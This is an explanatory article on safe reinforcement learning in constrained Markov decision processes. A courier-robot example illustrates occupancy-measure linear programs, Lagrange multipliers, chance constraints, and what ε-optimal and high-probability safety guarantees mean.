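# Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes: What "Epsilon-Optimal" and "Safe with High Probability" Guarantee

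## The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, observes what happens, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, a cost, and limits the average cost the learner may incur. For example, the reward might count parcels delivered, and the cost might count collisions on the way.

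Researchers widely use this model to study safe reinforcement learning. Someone who has to trust such a learner might want two guarantees: first, that with high probability every policy it runs while learning stays under the cost ceiling, and second, that the policy it returns earns within some small ε of the best policy that stays under the ceiling. Many theorems establish only a weaker form of the first guarantee, in which the learner may exceed the ceiling during training but its total excess is limited. The value of these guarantees depends a good deal on how the model defines and totals cost.

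The CMDP predates interest in safe reinforcement learning. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, maximised a long-run average reward under a limit on a long-run average cost, with computer and communication systems in mind. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* set out the general theory, and papers on learning in CMDPs still cite it as their starting point. The applications that Altman surveys in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* involve bounds on delay, lost data and throughput. Limiting an average is natural for dropped packets and less obviously so for collisions, though the mathematics is the same for both.

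### States, actions, rewards and costs

An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the learner sees the current state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each pair (s, a) has a reward r(s, a) and, in a CMDP, also a cost c(s, a).

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state at each step, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and samples one. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time step.

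There are two common ways of adding up what a policy earns. In the episodic version, the learner acts for H steps and then starts again, and

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

is its expected cumulative reward over one episode. Putting c in place of r gives the expected cumulative cost, V_c(π). The expectation E averages over the environment's randomness and over any dice the policy itself rolls. In the discounted version the run never ends, and a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its face value, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so that quantity plays roughly the part that H plays in the episodic version.

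The problem is then:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost threshold. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use this form, with episodes of length H. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work with discounting and treat the second quantity as a good that must come to at least some level b. Changing a sign turns one version into the other.

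A policy is feasible, or safe, if and only if V_c(π) ≤ d in the true environment. The threshold limits an average over episodes, unlike a chance constraint, which limits how often a single episode may go badly.

### A courier robot

Suppose a courier robot makes one delivery per episode and has two routes. The street earns a reward of 4 and never leads to a collision. The shortcut earns a reward of 10, but the robot collides with something with probability 0.2, at a cost of 1. The owner sets d = 0.1, which allows an average of one collision in ten deliveries.

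| Policy | V_r | V_c | Safe at d = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the street | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Always the shortcut | 10 | 0.2 | no |
| Shortcut with probability ½ | 7 | 0.1 | yes |

If the robot takes the shortcut with probability x, its expected reward is 4 + 6x and its expected cost is 0.2x. The cost threshold allows x up to 0.5, so the best safe policy has an expected reward of 7. A deterministic policy must either always take the shortcut, which exceeds the threshold, or never take it, which earns 4. Restricting the robot to deterministic policies therefore lowers its best safe reward by 3.

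This never happens in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a similar two-state example and notes that allowing only deterministic policies can lose as much as the gap between the best and the worst policy.

Now let the robot make ten deliveries per episode, with d = 1. The threshold allows an expected five shortcuts, and the best reward is 5 × 10 + 5 × 4 = 70. The robot can achieve this by tossing a fair coin before every delivery, or without a coin by taking the shortcut for the first five deliveries and the street for the rest. The second policy is possible because the robot's choice can now depend on which delivery it is making, and because the threshold allows a whole number of shortcuts. At d = 0.9 the robot may take 4.5 shortcuts on average, and it needs to toss a coin for one of the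 ten deliveries to achieve the best reward.

### Why the limit stays a constraint

An alternative is to drop the threshold and penalise collisions, so that the learner maximises V_r(π) − w·V_c(π) for some weight w. This gives an ordinary MDP, with one number to maximise. It also fits what the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals.

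In the courier example, no weight w singles out the policy that the owner wants. At w = 29 the shortcut is worth 10 − 5.8 = 4.2 and the street is worth 4, so the robot always takes the shortcut and has twice the permitted collisions. At w = 31 the shortcut is worth 3.8, and the robot never takes it. At exactly 30 the two routes tie, and every policy gets the same score, including the unsafe ones. Even finding this tipping point requires knowing the shortcut's 6 extra units of reward and 0.2 chance of collision, whereas the owner can set a limit of one collision in ten deliveries without knowing anything about the shortcut.

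Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly against fixed penalties in deep learning. A penalty weight has no meaning of its own, since it only sets an exchange rate between quantities that may have different units. Finding a good weight takes trial and error. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero, and a bisection search over penalty weights needed seven training runs. Their concern about accountability seems the most relevant to safety. Lowering w relaxes the rule just as raising d does, but less visibly, because it can pass for routine tuning.

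They think a penalty may well be better than a constraint when a quantity is a soft preference. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data.

### Solving a known CMDP as a linear program

If all the transition probabilities are known, an ordinary MDP is easy to solve by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. This relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from the current state onwards, whatever has happened so far. The principle can fail when there is a constraint. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a problem with limits on expected visit frequencies may have a unique optimal policy that violates the principle.

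The ten-delivery courier illustrates why. Suppose the policy uses the shortcut five times and then switches to the street. Someone who planned only the last five deliveries, with a budget of d = 1, would send the robot down the shortcut for all of them, and the expected cost of the whole episode would be 2. The right choice at delivery six depends on what the policy does at the other nine.

The best behaviour in a state can even depend on how often the robot starts somewhere else. If the robot again makes one delivery per episode, and only a fraction β of episodes start with a parcel for the side of town that has a shortcut, the robot may take the shortcut with probability 0.5/β when it is available, or always if β is 0.5 or less. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, has one policy that is best from every start. Tercan and Ozay (2025) stress in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov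 Decision Processes* that a change in the starting distribution means solving the CMDP again.

What does work is to change the unknowns. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the method for episodes of length H. For each step h, state s and action a, let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the policy is in state s at step h and picks a. These visit frequencies (the technical name is an occupancy measure) turn both totals into plain weighted sums:

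V_r(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) r_h(s, a) and V_c(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) c_h(s, a).

Not every table of numbers is a possible set of visit frequencies. The probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. That condition is linear as well, so the whole problem is a linear program, with μ(s) for the probability of starting in s:

```
maximise    Σ q_h(s,a) r_h(s,a)
subject to  Σ q_h(s,a) c_h(s,a) ≤ d
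            Σ_a q_1(s,a) = μ(s)                                    for every s
            Σ_a q_h(s,a) = Σ_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s|s',a') q_{h-1}(s',a')   for every s and h ≥ 2
            q_h(s,a) ≥ 0
```

Standard software can solve this program. The resulting policy chooses action a in state s at step h with probability q_h(s, a) / Σ_b q_h(s, b). For the single-delivery courier, the two unknowns are q(street) and q(shortcut), which add up to 1. The program maximises 4·q(street) + 10·q(shortcut) subject to 0.2·q(shortcut) ≤ 0.1, and the solution sets both unknowns to one half.

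The discounted version works the same way, with each visit weighted by γᵗ. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that, for any policy, even one that uses the past, applying the same division to its discounted visit frequencies gives a stationary policy with the same frequencies, and hence the same V_r and V_c. Remembering the past therefore gives no advantage in a discounted CMDP, though randomising may.

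The linear program also shows why an optimal policy may need to randomise. Without the cost constraint, the corners of the set of possible frequencies are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has a best point at a corner. The cost constraint cuts this set and can create a new corner partway along an edge between two deterministic policies. Similarly, Beutler and Ross proved for long-run averages that some optimal policy is either deterministic or uses a biased coin to choose between two deterministic policies at each step. More generally, some optimal policy adds no more extra actions by randomising than there are constraints. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves this even when each total has its own discount factor. With a single safety limit, the policy therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

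*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that randomised policies are hard to defend where accountability and explanation matter, as in autonomous driving. But ruling them out makes the computation much harder. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The proof takes a map of N places and gives a reward of 1 each time the policy leaves a chosen starting place. A deterministic policy has a total discounted reward of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it visits all N places before returning to the start. Two constraints can force the total to equal that value, so a test for feasibility would also determine whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

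### The Lagrange multiplier

The second way of solving a known CMDP goes back to charging for cost, but treats the price as something to solve for. Define

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ·(V_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, finding the best π is an ordinary MDP problem with reward r − λc, so working backwards is valid again. Let g(λ) be the best achievable score. It is never below the best safe reward, because a safe policy has V_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so its score is at least its reward. For CMDPs, the smallest value of g in fact equals the best safe reward. This property is called strong duality, and the λ that attains the minimum is the Lagrange multiplier.

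For the courier with one delivery, g(λ) = max(4, 10 − 0.2λ) + 0.1λ. This falls from 10 at λ = 0 to a minimum of 7 at λ = 30 and then rises, so the multiplier is 30. It equals 6/0.2, the reward gained per unit of extra permitted cost. If the owner raises d from 0.1 to 0.11, the robot may take the shortcut 55% of the time, and its reward rises by 0.3 to 7.3. The gain per unit of cost is 0.3/0.01, which is again 30. The ten-delivery version has the same multiplier because the ratio of extra reward to extra cost is the same on each trip.

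The best reward rises by 30 per unit of d, the value of the multiplier, only until d = 0.2. From there the robot always takes the shortcut, so raising d further adds no reward. Tercan and Ozay show that a multiplier found for one threshold gives an upper bound on the best reward at every other threshold, without solving the problem again. For the courier the bound is 4 + 30d. At d = 0.15 that gives 8.5, which is exact, and at d = 0.3 it gives 13, while the best reward is 10.

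Knowing the multiplier is not enough to find the right policy. At λ = 30 every policy ties, as with the penalty weight, so maximising L(π, 30) may return "always the shortcut". Algorithms instead adjust λ as they go, raising it when the current policy's expected cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below d. If the courier's λ starts at 0 and changes by 80 × (V_c(π) − 0.1) each round, the best response is the shortcut while λ goes through 0, 8, 16 and 24. At 32 the best response becomes the street, which lowers λ to 24 and brings back the shortcut, and the two then alternate forever. No single round produces the right policy. Over 100 rounds, however, the shortcut comes up 52 times, so a courier that picks one of the 100 policies at random before each episode has an expected reward of 7.12 and an expected cost of 0.104.

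A policy that is chosen at random at the start of an episode and followed throughout is called a mixture policy, and the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues returns one. They prove that with enough rounds and suitable step sizes, both the shortfall in reward and the excess over the threshold become arbitrarily small. In the courier's case an excess of 0.004 remains, so a robot with a strict limit of 0.1 would need a target slightly below it.

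### Room for safe choice

How large can the multiplier get? That depends on how much slack the safest behaviour leaves. The Slater constant is

ζ = d − min V_c(π),

the gap between the threshold and the cost of the least costly policy. For the courier that policy is always the street, with cost 0, so ζ is 0.1 with one delivery and 1 with ten. The tenfold difference comes from adding up over a longer episode, and the slack per delivery is the same. A value of ζ therefore means little until one knows the scale of the total cost.

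If ζ is positive, the multiplier cannot be too large. The least costly policy scores its own reward plus λζ, and at the right λ no policy can score more than the best safe reward. Rearranging gives

λ ≤ (best safe reward − reward of the least costly policy) / ζ.

For the courier this is (7 − 4)/0.1 = 30 with one delivery and (70 − 40)/1 = 30 with ten, so the bound is exact in this example. Beutler and Ross already had the qualitative result that the multiplier is finite whenever some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. An algorithm that searches for λ uses the bound to limit its search range. When ζ is very small, the bound is very large, and a small error in estimating the cost can determine whether the chosen policy is safe. The same constant appears later in the amount of data a learner needs if its final policy may not exceed d at all.

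### When nobody knows the risks

Both methods require a known table of transition probabilities, which most applications lack. In the courier example, the owner can choose the 0.1, but the robot is not told the transition probability of 0.2.

If the true chance of a collision on the shortcut is p, the robot can take the shortcut on at most 0.1/p of its trips and stay within the limit (or on all of them, if p is 0.1 or less). When p is 0.2, a robot that estimates it as 0.15 takes the shortcut on two-thirds of its trips, and its expected cost is 0.133, a third over the limit. A robot that estimates p as 0.4 takes the shortcut on a quarter of its trips, and its expected reward is 5.5 instead of 7. Errors like these are easy to make with small samples. With p = 0.2, ten trips down the shortcut pass without a collision about 11% of the time.

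The source of the data also matters. Vaswani and colleagues give their learner a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample outcome for any action in any state, so collisions during training hurt nobody. Efroni and colleagues' learner has no simulator and runs whole episodes in the real environment. They accept that it will sometimes break the constraints, so long as the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues point out that violations during training can damage equipment or injure workers. The courier can learn p only by driving down the shortcut, and if its owner wants every training policy to be safe, those trips are subject to the same limit of 0.1.

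## Expected cost, the chance of a costly episode, and confidence in the learner

Suppose the maker of a courier robot announces that it is "safe with high probability". That phrase can mean at least three things, and they permit very different amounts of damage. Write C for the total cost of one episode, so that V_c(π) is the average of C, and write m for a limit on a single episode. The maker might mean any of these:

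- The expected cost is at most d, or V_c(π) ≤ d.
- A single episode exceeds its limit with probability at most α, or P(C > m) ≤ α. This is a chance constraint.
- With probability at least 1 − δ over the whole learning run, the learner's policies satisfy one of the two conditions above.

The parameter δ limits the chance that unlucky data lead the learner to violate some condition, so the guarantee means little until one knows what that condition is. In most papers on CMDPs, it is the limit on expected cost. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) say so explicitly in an appendix to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every training policy and the returned policy have expected cost at most d. They add that this is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d".

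The symbols don't reliably indicate which guarantee a paper gives. Several papers on chance constraints write δ for the quantity called α here, and at least one uses α for the required probability of staying safe.

An example shows how α and δ differ. If 1,000 owners each train a courier robot from scratch, with δ = 0.05 and an expected-cost limit of d, then on average at most 50 of them end up with a robot whose expected cost is over d. The other robots also have collisions, but their expected cost is within the limit. Differences between single deliveries average out over many episodes, but a robot whose policy is over the limit stays over it for as long as it runs that policy.

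### Three policies with the same average

With ten deliveries per episode and d = 1, three of the courier's policies have an expected reward of 70 and an expected cost of exactly 1. In the first, the courier takes the shortcut for five deliveries and then the street for the other five. In the second, the courier tosses a fair coin before each delivery to choose the route. In the third, a mixture policy, the courier tosses one fair coin in the morning and takes the same route all day.

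| Policy | Any collision | More than one | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed shortcuts | 67.2% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| A toss at each delivery | 65.1% | 26.4% | 1.3% |
| One toss for the episode | 44.6% | 31.2% | 6.0% |

Unlike an expected-cost limit, a chance constraint can distinguish between these policies, but their ranking depends on the owner's choice of m. If the limit is one collision and α is 0.3, the single toss fails and the other two pass. If the limit is zero collisions and α is 0.5, only the single toss passes. The single toss concentrates all ten shortcuts in half of the episodes, so more episodes have no collisions, but more also have many.

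The differences get much larger when costs vary in size. Suppose there is also a mountain road with the same reward of 10, where the robot never scratches anything but has a 0.0002 chance per trip of an accident with cost 1,000. The road's expected cost per trip is 0.2, the same as the shortcut's, so five trips exactly meet the threshold. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on constraints that target the costly tail, objects to expected-cost limits because a policy can meet them by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

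A chance constraint does not automatically fix this. With a cost limit of 1, an episode with five trips on the mountain road exceeds the limit about 0.1% of the time, compared with 26.3% for five shortcuts. At α = 0.05 the owner would have to reject the shortcuts, which risk scratches, and accept the mountain road, which risks accidents. This would hold even if an accident cost a million, because a chance constraint restricts how often an episode exceeds the limit, not by how much. Expected cost, by contrast, rises with the size of the accident. An owner who worries about both frequency and severity needs either two limits or a very small α.

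Neither condition makes each action safe. Each of the five fixed shortcuts has a 20% chance of a collision. If the owner allowed an expected cost of at most 0.1 for each action actually taken, the robot could never use the shortcut, and its reward would fall from 70 to 40. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) treats such step-by-step limits as separate problems from cumulative ones.

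Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to turn a cumulative cost budget into a limit on each action. Before each action, a filter divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps, tightens this limit in dense or changing traffic, and replaces any action whose estimated cost exceeds it. In four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline learner had no safety constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter would add to a policy that already meets a budget. The guarantee requires an accurate cost estimate and an acceptable fallback action in every state.

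### Getting from an average to a chance

A limit on expected cost does imply something about single episodes. If costs are never negative, every episode with C ≥ x contributes at least x to the average, so

P(C ≥ x) ≤ V_c(π) / x.

Collisions come in whole numbers, so "more than one" means at least two. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of 1 allows this in at most half of all episodes. The true figures were 26% to 31%. The average alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a robot with exactly two collisions in half its episodes and none in the rest would also have an expected cost of 1.

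An owner can also use Markov's inequality to choose an expected-cost limit low enough to enforce the chance constraint. This is simple but can give up reward unnecessarily. For α = 0.27 and a limit of one collision, the inequality gives V_c(π) ≤ 0.54, which permits 2.7 shortcuts on average and a reward of 56.2. Always taking five shortcuts also satisfies the chance constraint, and earns a reward of 70.

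The practical effect of replacing a chance constraint with a Markov limit varies. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) compares the two on a battery in a simulated power network, where the chance constraint allowed the total overload to exceed its limit with probability at most 0.15. The best policy under the chance constraint had a return of 4.464, and the best mixture under the corresponding Markov limit had a return of 4.455, which is 0.2% lower. The effect on learning was larger. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the chance-constrained learner returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. The learner with the Markov limit used the same kind of confidence sets but returned no policy even with 10,000 samples per state and action, because it could not yet show that any policy met such a tight limit.

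Conversely, a chance constraint places almost no limit on expected cost unless the cost of an episode is capped. If C never exceeds some maximum M, the expected cost is at most m + α(M − m). For ten deliveries with at most one collision each, M is 10, so with m = 1 and α = 0.05 the bound is 1.45. On the mountain road, M is 10,000, and the same m and α give a bound of about 501.

### Counting unsafe steps

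When the designer can list the unsafe states, there is a more direct link. Set the cost to 1 on every step in an unsafe state and to 0 otherwise. Then V_c(π) is the expected number of unsafe steps, and

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ expected number of unsafe steps,

because any episode with an unsafe step has a count of at least 1. An ordinary CMDP with this indicator cost and d = α therefore enforces a chance constraint with a limit of zero unsafe steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) used this kind of rewriting early on, since it makes standard learning algorithms applicable.

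The indicator cost can be more practical for training, even when the chance is what matters. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that training their robots directly on the chance constraint tended to stall. They suspect the signal is too sparse, with only one yes or no per episode. They used a smoothed indicator cost instead.

They also used discounting, which weakens the link because late unsafe steps count for less than early ones. By their bound, the chance of an unsafe step in an episode of T + 1 steps can exceed α by at most αT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ). With ten steps, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the excess is at most a quarter of a percentage point. With 500 steps, the bound is far above 1, which is too large to give any guarantee. A designer can restore the exact guarantee by tightening the threshold, but the policy will be more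 cautious.

### Why the two conditions are still not equivalent

The indicator version implies the chance constraint, but the reverse does not hold, as both Mestres and colleagues and Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise. An episode that is unsafe at all H steps adds H to the count of unsafe steps but is only one bad episode. A policy can therefore satisfy the chance constraint with an expected count as high as αH, while the indicator version requires it to be at most α.

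Chen and colleagues use this to bound the lost reward. Let λ be the Lagrange multiplier of the indicator problem, the reward gained per unit of extra permitted cost. Moving the threshold from α to αH can raise the best reward by at most λα(H − 1), so using the indicator cost loses at most that much. They divide the count by the number of steps, which rescales λ but does not change the bound. In their simulated navigation tasks, policies trained on the chance itself generally had a higher return than those trained on the indicator cost at the same level of safety.

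Suppose the courier robot's owner wants no collisions in at least 95% of episodes. The indicator version requires V_c(π) ≤ 0.05, so the robot may take an average of one shortcut every four episodes, and its reward is 41.5. With λ = 30 and H = 10, the bound limits the best reward under the chance constraint to 41.5 + 13.5 = 55.

The actual best is 44.2, if the robot can remember whether it has collided. It takes the shortcut on the first delivery with probability ¼. If it collides on that trip, it takes the shortcut on all nine remaining deliveries, because the episode has already failed and further collisions do not change that. Otherwise it stays on the street. This policy averages 0.14 collisions per episode, nearly three times as many as the indicator version allows.

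Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, describe the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that must reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard formulation, it occasionally "gives up" on a delivery because failed trips use little energy. They leave the energy used on failed trips out of the objective, so that failing no longer improves it. Average energy use on successful trips fell from 21.8 to 19.7. They accept that failed trips may use more energy. Whether that is a good trade depends on the application. If a failed trip is a crashed drone, its battery use hardly matters, but if a robot keeps driving after a scratch, what it does next matters a great deal.

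### Policies that remember what they have spent

Remembering the past gives no advantage in a discounted CMDP with an expected-cost limit, but it can make a large difference under a chance constraint. Letting a robot stop limiting its costs after a failure is one way this happens, but not the only one.

Suppose the owner allows at most one collision per episode, with α = 0. If the robot's route can depend only on which delivery it is making, it can take the shortcut only once, because two shortcuts might mean two collisions, and its reward is 46. If the route can also depend on past collisions, the robot can take the shortcut until its first collision and the street from then on. It then takes 4.46 shortcuts on average, has a reward of 66.8, and never has more than one collision, whatever the true risk on the shortcut. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general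 point that policies that cannot adapt to past costs must either be overly conservative or risk breaking the budget.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example that is about as small as possible. Two actions lead to the same state, one at a cost of 0 and the other at a cost of 1, and the budget is 1. A risky action in that state fits within the budget only if the zero-cost action came first, so no rule that looks only at the current state can get both cases right.

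However, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that when the robot must stay within its damage budget with certainty, it can store the remaining budget instead of its whole history. For the ten-delivery courier, this means adding the number of collisions so far to the state and treating all counts above one as the same.

Once the state includes this memory, a chance constraint can be written as an expected-cost limit. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) adds a flag that records whether the system has been safe so far, and assigns a cost of 1 only at the first violation. Each episode's total cost is therefore 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of a violation. This makes the constraint V_c(π) ≤ α in the enlarged problem equivalent to the chance constraint,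 without the slack that comes from counting every unsafe step. The linear program from the previous section solves the enlarged problem when the model is small and known.

Chance constraints are harder mostly because they make the problem larger. Tracking the courier's collision count at most triples the number of states. Costs that can take any value between 0 and 1 create far more possible totals, potentially infinitely many, so they must be rounded.

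### Learning under a chance constraint

Lu and Yi show how to do the rounding safely when the transition probabilities are unknown. They consider a discounted run with a budget m for the total cost, and they draw samples from a generative model. Their method has four steps.

1. Cut off the run at a point after which the remaining discounted cost is too small to matter, and subtract that small amount from the budget. Round the budget down to a grid and each cost up. If the rounded total stays within the rounded budget, the true total stays within m.
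2. Draw the same number of samples for every state and action, and form a set of transition probabilities that are plausible given those samples.
3. Work backwards from the end to fill in a table with the probability of overspending from each state, remaining budget and time. At each entry, use the worst plausible transition probabilities. The result for the starting state is what Lu and Yi call a certificate, an upper bound on the policy's true chance of exceeding its budget.
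4. Among the policies whose certificate is below α by a set margin, return the one with the highest estimated reward.

The second and third steps avoid a common statistical problem: a learner that tests many policies on the same data and picks the one with the best estimate will tend to pick a policy whose estimate is too favorable by chance. Here the only statistical claim is that the true transition probabilities lie in the plausible sets. If they do, the certificates are valid for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

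With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy satisfies the original chance constraint, and its reward is within ε of a comparison policy (plus any error made by the planner). The comparison is with the best policy that passes the rounded test with a margin ρ to spare, not with the best policy overall. For S states and A actions, the number of samples needed grows as

S·A·[ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

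apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how many next states an action can lead to. The ε term is the same as in an ordinary discounted MDP. The ρ term pays for certainty about policies close to the limit. Lu and Yi also prove that no learner can do substantially better in general, so the extra difficulty of chance constraints is not mainly a need for more data.

One drawback is the need for more computation. The theorem covers deterministic policies and assumes a planner can find the best certified one, which is NP-hard in general. It also assumes a known cap on the number of possible next states. If no policy passes the test, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved, which seems right.

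### Why δ cannot be zero

An owner can set α to 0 and still let the robot use the shortcut, as the example of the robot with a memory showed. Setting δ to 0 is harder because a learner's samples can be misleading. Suppose a learner tries the shortcut 20 times in a simulator, where the true risk of a collision is 0.2 per trip. With probability 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%, it sees no collisions, and its data are the same as if the shortcut were harmless.

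More trials make this less likely, but no finite number makes it impossible. If the risk is 0.2 per trip, a learner that treats the shortcut as harmless after n clean trips will be wrong with probability 0.8ⁿ. It can have δ = 0 only if no number of clean trips would lead it to treat the shortcut as harmless, and then the trials serve no purpose.

Fortunately, making δ small is cheap. To get 0.8ⁿ below δ, the learner needs

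n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/0.8)

trials. That is 14 for δ = 0.05 and 62 for δ = 0.000001. The factor log(1/δ) becomes about 4.6 times as large, while the chance of being misled shrinks 50,000-fold.

The same logarithm appears in most guarantees of this kind. To estimate a collision probability to within ε, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires log(2/δ)/(2ε²) trials. At ε = 0.05, that is 738 trials for δ = 0.05 and 2,902 for δ = 0.000001. Halving ε would also take about four times as many trials. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm checks each policy against many randomly drawn models of the environment. The number of models likewise grows with log(1/δ), but this requires more computation rather than more data.

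The overall chance of failure depends on how many claims a given δ covers. In Mestres and colleagues' analysis, each policy update has its own small chance of going wrong, so the chance that at least one of K updates goes wrong is at most K times as large. To keep the total at 0.05 over 1,000 updates, each update needs a δ of 0.00005, which raises log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 9.9. The 2δ in Vignola and colleagues' theorem also adds two chances of failure: one δ covers errors in the learned model, and the other covers the risk that none of the randomly drawn models is close to the truth.

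Even a tiny δ accounts only for unlucky samples, and only if the theorem's assumptions are true. If the simulator has the wrong collision risk, more simulated trips will tighten the learner's estimate around that wrong value.

A small α is much harder to demonstrate by testing alone. Suppose the owner tests a finished policy and no episode exceeds the limit. The owner needs 59 such episodes to conclude with δ = 0.05 that the chance of a bad episode is at most 0.05, and about three million to conclude that it is at most one in a million.

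## What epsilon-optimal means when safety is a constraint

A courier robot that always takes the street satisfies every safety condition described so far, but it earns a reward of 4 when another safe policy could earn 7. Because a learner could meet those conditions without learning anything useful, papers add a guarantee about reward, usually that the returned policy is ε-optimal.

### Probably approximately correct

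The guarantee comes from supervised learning, where a program learns to classify things from labelled examples. Steier (2025) recounts in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that Leslie Valiant proposed that a learner should, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a classifier with error at most ε. The number of examples it needs should grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Such a learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where δ quantifies "probably" and ε quantifies "approximately". Alexander Strehl, Lihong Li and Michael Littman later adapted the idea to MDPs, where the learner's own actions determine what data it sees.

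In an ordinary MDP, an (ε, δ)-PAC learner runs for at most N(ε, δ) episodes and then returns a policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward of π is at most ε below that of the best policy.

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, pointed out that this definition covers only the reward, and gave an early version for CMDPs. The constrained guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

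V_r(π) ≥ V_r(π\*) − ε and V_c(π) ≤ d,

where π\* is the best feasible policy. This is the strict form. The relaxed form, which HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues use, lets the cost exceed d by up to ε.

### Measuring against the best safe policy

For the one-delivery courier, π\* takes the shortcut half the time and earns 7, so with ε = 0.5 the target is 6.5. A robot that takes the shortcut with probability x earns 4 + 6x. It reaches the target if x is at least 0.417 and is safe if x is at most 0.5, so any x from 0.417 to 0.5 satisfies the guarantee.

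Always taking the shortcut earns 10, which is 3.5 above the target, but causes twice the permitted collisions. In an ordinary MDP, no policy earns more than the benchmark, so any policy that comes close to it is nearly optimal. In a CMDP, an unsafe policy can earn more than π\*, so satisfying the reward inequality doesn't make a policy nearly optimal unless it also meets a condition on cost.

If the benchmark were the unsafe value of 10, the target would be 9.5, and the robot would have to take the shortcut on at least 91.7% of its trips to reach it. No safe policy takes the shortcut that often, so no learner could meet both the target and the safety constraint.

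The benchmark also moves with the threshold. If the owner lowers d to 0.01, the best safe reward is 4.3, and a robot that never leaves the street is 0.5-optimal. "ε-optimal" therefore describes a distance from the best safe policy, which may itself be poor. (Some theorems for continuous systems narrow the benchmark further, to the policies a learner can reach safely from where it starts.)

An owner can't verify ε-optimality just by testing the finished robot. Enough test deliveries will show that it earns about 6.6 and has a collision on about 9% of its trips, but they won't show that the optimal return is 7, because that depends on policies the robot isn't running. For ordinary MDPs, Steier recommends policy certificates, which are upper bounds on how far the current policy is from the best one, calculated from the data. The owner would deploy the policy only once its certificate is small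 enough.

### Why there has to be an ε

Suppose the collision risk p is unknown but above 0.1. The best safe policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.1/p, so every value of p has a different best policy. After n trial trips, the learner has seen one of 2ⁿ possible sequences of collisions and safe trips. If it uses a fixed rule to choose a policy from each sequence, it can return at most 2ⁿ different policies. But p can take infinitely many values, so for all but finitely many of them, the learner cannot return exactly the best safe policy.

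An ordinary MDP is a little easier, because some deterministic policy is optimal and there are only finitely many of those, so a learner can find an exactly optimal one. However, there is no limit on how much data this might take. Telling apart two routes that succeed with probabilities 0.500 and 0.501 takes on the order of a million trips. If an error of ε is allowed, the learner doesn't have to resolve differences too small to matter.

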